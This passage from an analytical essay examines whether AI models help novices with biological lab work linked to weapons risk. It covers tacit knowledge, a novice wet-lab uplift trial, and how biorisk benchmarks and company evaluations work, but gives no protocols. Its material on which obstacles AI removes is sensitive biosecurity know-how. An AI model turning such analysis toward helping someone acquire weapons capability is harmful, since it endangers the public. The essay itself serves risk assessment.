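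One of her examples, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is Soviet anthrax production. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but its staff couldn't produce it until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the method to the site then took three years of the five-year effort. A lack of written information therefore can't have been the whole problem.

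Ouagrham-Gormley thinks much of the missing knowledge belongs to teams and organisations rather than to individuals. Such shared knowledge matters more for a weapons programme than for one beginner culturing cells. Her point about personal skill applies most directly to the trial. Some of that skill is unconscious, and experts who don't realise that something they do is important can't write it down, so a model can't learn it from their writing.

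Her argument also overlaps with the competing explanation. She says that people who don't know the field can't tell when a model's guidance is wrong, which is a failure of recognition. Some of the local conditions that make a protocol fail, such as the acidity of the water or the make of the equipment, are easy to put into words. A novice who knew they mattered could tell the model about them, so leaving them out is a failure of asking. Her distinct claim is that novices would struggle to use even error-free instructions, because instructions don't give anyone laboratory skill.

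Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, who served on the advisory board of Hong and colleagues' trial, writes in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI works with information people can quantify or codify. She says it is no use for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work, which can't be written down. She is discussing the use of AI to detect weapons programmes, so this is only indirect evidence about novices. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* applies the same idea to the laboratory, arguing that published protocols exist for most of the relevant techniques and that the hard part is carrying them out. If so, a model that makes instructions easier to find should change little.

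#### The case against the tacit-knowledge barrier

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this view creates a false sense of security. In an earlier version, from June 2025, they say that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires any tacit knowledge.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily express it. They divide what people usually call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model could explain many of these in words. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but thinks analysts who define it this way leave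 out the rest.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who built a bomb with information from the internet despite having no real scientific training. According to the commentary, they consider his chemistry more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology used in work with animal viruses. But his notes show that following written instructions wasn't enough, and he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems. He therefore seems to have needed practical skill but acquired it without a teacher. He is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people have tried something similar and failed.

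Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. This is evidence that the models had relevant knowledge. But Brent and McKelvey asked the questions themselves and didn't test the guidance in a lab, so their result can't show whether a novice would have got the same guidance or could have followed it.

#### What beginners learned without a teacher

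Hong and colleagues' trial tests a small part of this dispute. They write that participants succeeded at cell culture much more often than anticipated, which challenges the belief that people need a mentor to learn sterile technique and to judge cells by eye. The success rate was surprising relative to that belief, but when planning the trial they had assumed that 53% of the controls would succeed, and 55% did.

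Of the 49 controls who kept their cells alive through one round of growth, 42 (86%) completed all three rounds, compared with 53 of 58 model users (91%). About 11 percentage points of the model users' 14-point lead had already appeared by the end of the first round. So most of the difficulty lay in getting the method to work once, and the models seem to have helped mainly with that. If unsteady hands had been the main problem, more people should have failed in the later rounds, although they could start again as many times as they liked.

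Pipetting was the trial's most purely manual task. So few people passed at first that on the second day the team added an easier standard to let participants move on to other tasks. About four in five people in each group eventually met the original standard, but those with models typically needed five attempts and the controls eight. The median time to success was about two days with models and three without, though a second measure of speed, averaged over the whole trial, showed no clear difference. The models may have helped people learn a manual skill, but the task also required arithmetic to work out dilutions.

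If demonstrations teach what text can't, people who watched more of them should do better. Among the controls, each additional standard deviation of YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of success in cell culture (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.67). Among participants with models, the odds ratio was 1.08 (0.52 to 2.30). Perhaps the models replaced some of the videos, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The association could also arise because determined people both search more and work more carefully.

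Together, these results make hand skill an unlikely main reason for the failures in cloning. Much of the handwork in cloning is pipetting, which most participants learned, yet fewer than one in five completed the task. Hand skill is a more plausible reason for the failures in virus production, because a beginner had to do about as well as the team's own staff to pass. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, the team lowered the pass mark to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of material. They set the new mark to match what their staff had achieved.

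None of this refutes Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about weapons, because the team provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the cloning and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one workflow. Epoch AI notes that virologists see access to such a laboratory as a serious obstacle in itself and don't consider physical skill clearly more important than other obstacles.

#### How to separate hand skill from failed elicitation

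A trial could give some novices correct instructions, written by an expert for the exact equipment and materials available. If they failed as often as novices who got their instructions from a model, better questions to the model wouldn't have helped, and the likely cause would be a lack of hand skill. If far more of them succeeded, the problem would be the instructions, either because the model didn't know the answer or because the novices using it didn't obtain the answer or follow it.

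In the reverse test, an experienced technician would follow word for word the instructions that novices had obtained from models. If the technician succeeded where the novices had failed, the novices lacked skill.

No laboratory trial of language models seems to have run either test. The Soviet plant comes closest to the first test, since its staff had the designers' protocols and still failed. But it had no comparison group, and its staff were making a weapon in bulk.

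### Did the models know enough about cloning?

The strongest evidence that the models lacked knowledge comes from cloning, where they often gave wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues gave participants the sequences of 17 DNA fragments and of the two larger molecules they had to build. Participants had to work out which fragments to use and choose the other materials from the inventory. The 17 fragments can form more than 130,000 different sets, so participants were very unlikely to pick the right one by guessing.

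A model can score well on a benchmark of separate cloning questions and still often get a whole cloning plan wrong. Suppose a plan requires ten choices and the model gets each one right about 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole plan right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 98% per choice, the figure is about 82%, so an eight-point rise in the benchmark score would more than double the chance of a usable plan. The K that matters in the laboratory is the chance that the whole plan is right.

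#### Scores on sequence and cloning questions

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their results on Cloning Scenarios, a question set in LAB-Bench. Another set, SeqQA, covers handling DNA and protein sequences. By June 2025, Epoch AI considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, with the best models close to full marks. Epoch AI's data included Claude Opus 4, which participants in the trial could use.

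This may overstate how reliable the models were. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored only 63% on 28 LAB-Bench questions. Both findings could be right, because LAB-Bench covers many kinds of question and a small selection can be harder than the whole. But the 63% score is a reason to doubt that 2025 models had mastered practical biology. And if Epoch AI is right that most of LAB-Bench is saturated, higher scores from 2026 models can't show whether they would get the trial's cloning task right.

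Software should help a good deal, because a chatbot that writes out a long DNA sequence can drop or change a letter without any sign of an error, while an ordinary program compares two sequences exactly. Hong and colleagues name Biomni Lab as one of the specialised systems that make fewer such errors, but they don't give error rates for it or for the models in their own trial. On a programming task about DNA fragments in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 78% and controls 17%, which hints at what software can do. But this was only one task, and the participants had backgrounds in science or engineering, so it isn't a fair comparison with the laboratory trial. A proper test would give the same model the same cloning problems with and without sequence software.

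The trial's partial results also fit the idea that the models were roughly right but not exact. To reach the halfway mark in cloning, participants had to build at least one of the two molecules with no more than ten errors in the important regions. Twenty-two people with models did so, compared with 18 controls. Full success required both molecules to match their targets, apart from a few permitted differences, and 12 people with models achieved it, compared with 14 controls. Of those who reached the halfway mark, 55% with models and 78% without finished. If the models made no difference at this stage, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine. The gap may also simply reflect the extra work of building a second molecule, so this is only weak support.

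#### How to separate missing knowledge from failed elicitation

The trial's cloning task is unusually well suited to testing whether the models knew the answer. The team could give the task description, the sequences and the inventory directly to the same models many times and count how often they chose the right fragments and materials. This would provide a model-alone score, which the rest of the laboratory work lacks, and let the team calculate the realised share for this one step.

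Suppose the models alone chose correctly in 80% of runs, while controls and participants with models both did so in 30%. The realised share would be zero, and the participants would have failed to use the models' knowledge. If the models alone had also chosen correctly in only 30% of runs, better questions would hardly have helped, unless an expert's wording produced much better results.

Someone could then search the conversations for the right materials. A computer could do much of the searching because the right list for this task is known in advance, whereas for most of the trial's tasks, experts would have to read the transcripts to find wrong advice. If the right list appeared in a conversation and the participant requested something else, the participant would have failed to recognize it.

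Hong and colleagues recorded the conversations but haven't reported a test of this kind. Such a test will get harder to run as companies withdraw old models. OpenAI has already withdrawn the model used in the Oxford medical trial.

### What a benchmark question gives away

Benchmarks could also exaggerate how much a model can help in the lab, because an expert has already described the problem in technical terms and often listed the possible answers. A trained researcher can do the same for a real problem. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems while their own participants gained little.

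#### Epoch AI's review of the companies' tests

Epoch AI published its analysis of eight AI companies' biological risk evaluations in June 2025, about two weeks before Hong and colleagues' trial began. Benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published no results.

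The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Epoch AI considers VCT by far the most informative, because its questions cover practical problems that arise in work with viruses. Many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find an error that the test's designers inserted into a published protocol. Real mistakes may look quite different, and someone in a laboratory could look up the correct protocol.

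*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) acknowledges some of this, describing its biology questions as mainly a test of knowledge, including the knowledge needed to work out why an experiment has failed. It responds to the objection that equipment and materials are the real obstacle by arguing that automation and outsourcing may make these easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get past such obstacles. Both arguments are reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't show that a novice could use it.

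Epoch AI concludes that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not be useful to an amateur. Epoch AI therefore found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely right to introduce stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule the risk out. The trial's result is consistent with this view. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* agrees that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that evaluations are still important as weaker evidence.

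#### Do the answer options raise the score?

Answer options help a model in an obvious way, because it can guess. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with n options for each question:

score = k + (1 − k) / n

A score of 70% on questions with four options then means that k is 60%, so guessing added ten points. The model would gain more by ruling out one or two implausible options. A novice at the bench has no list of possible answers to give the model.

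For VCT, however, the answer options don't seem to explain the high scores. SecureBio designed the questions to be asked as ordinary multiple choice, as a list from which the model picks every true statement, or with no options, in which case graders mark a written answer against a rubric. The usual scores come from the list format. Epoch AI compared the published results and found that models did worse in this format than in either of the others.

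The comparison counts against the idea that models score well on VCT only because they can see the possible answers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the options, because the marking changes too. Questions that ask for every true statement are marked all or nothing, while a rubric may be more lenient.

The strict marking may understate the model's useful knowledge. OpenAI's o3, which was available in the laboratory trial, scored 43.8% on VCT. If every question had six statements and the model's errors were independent, that score would mean it judged about 87% of individual statements correctly (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43). By the same calculation, the experts' 22% corresponds to about 78%. A novice who asks about one possible cause at a time might get a right answer much more often than 43.8% of the time.

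Results from medicine also suggest that models don't need answer options. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, without a list to choose from. But one participant in Zhang and colleagues' study found that including the options changed a model's answer.

#### Does the expert's wording raise the score?

All three versions of VCT keep the expert's description of the problem, so comparing them can't show how much that description helps. Researchers could test this by giving the same model each problem in three forms: the expert's question with answer options, the expert's question without them, and a novice's own account of the same failed experiment.

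effect of the options = score with options − score without options

effect of the wording = score with expert's wording − score with novice's wording

If a model scored 80%, 65% and 40% on the three forms (invented figures), the answer options would account for 15 points of the drop and the wording for 25. Only the 15 points would support the rival explanation. The other 25 would be failed elicitation, because the model has the knowledge and gives it to someone who can describe the problem properly. So the claim that benchmarks make models look better than they are because experts write the questions largely restates the original explanation.

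The test would also need to distinguish facts the novice left out because they didn't know they mattered from facts they never noticed. A biologist could look at the same dish and write a fourth description, using only what the novice had seen. If the model did well with that description, the novice had the facts but presented them badly, whereas a poor result would mean that the novice had missed something and that the problem was partly a lack of skill at observing.

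Nobody seems to have published this comparison for biology. The closest experiments split instructions into pieces, keeping the facts the same and changing only how the model received them, but they used a simulated user and tasks from other fields.

Question format also can't explain why novices with a model scored below the best model alone on several of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Both answered the same expert-written questions, so both could use any clues in the wording or the options. Hand skill can't explain the gap either, since the tests involved no laboratory work. In the laboratory, all of these causes could operate at once, and completion rates alone can't separate them.
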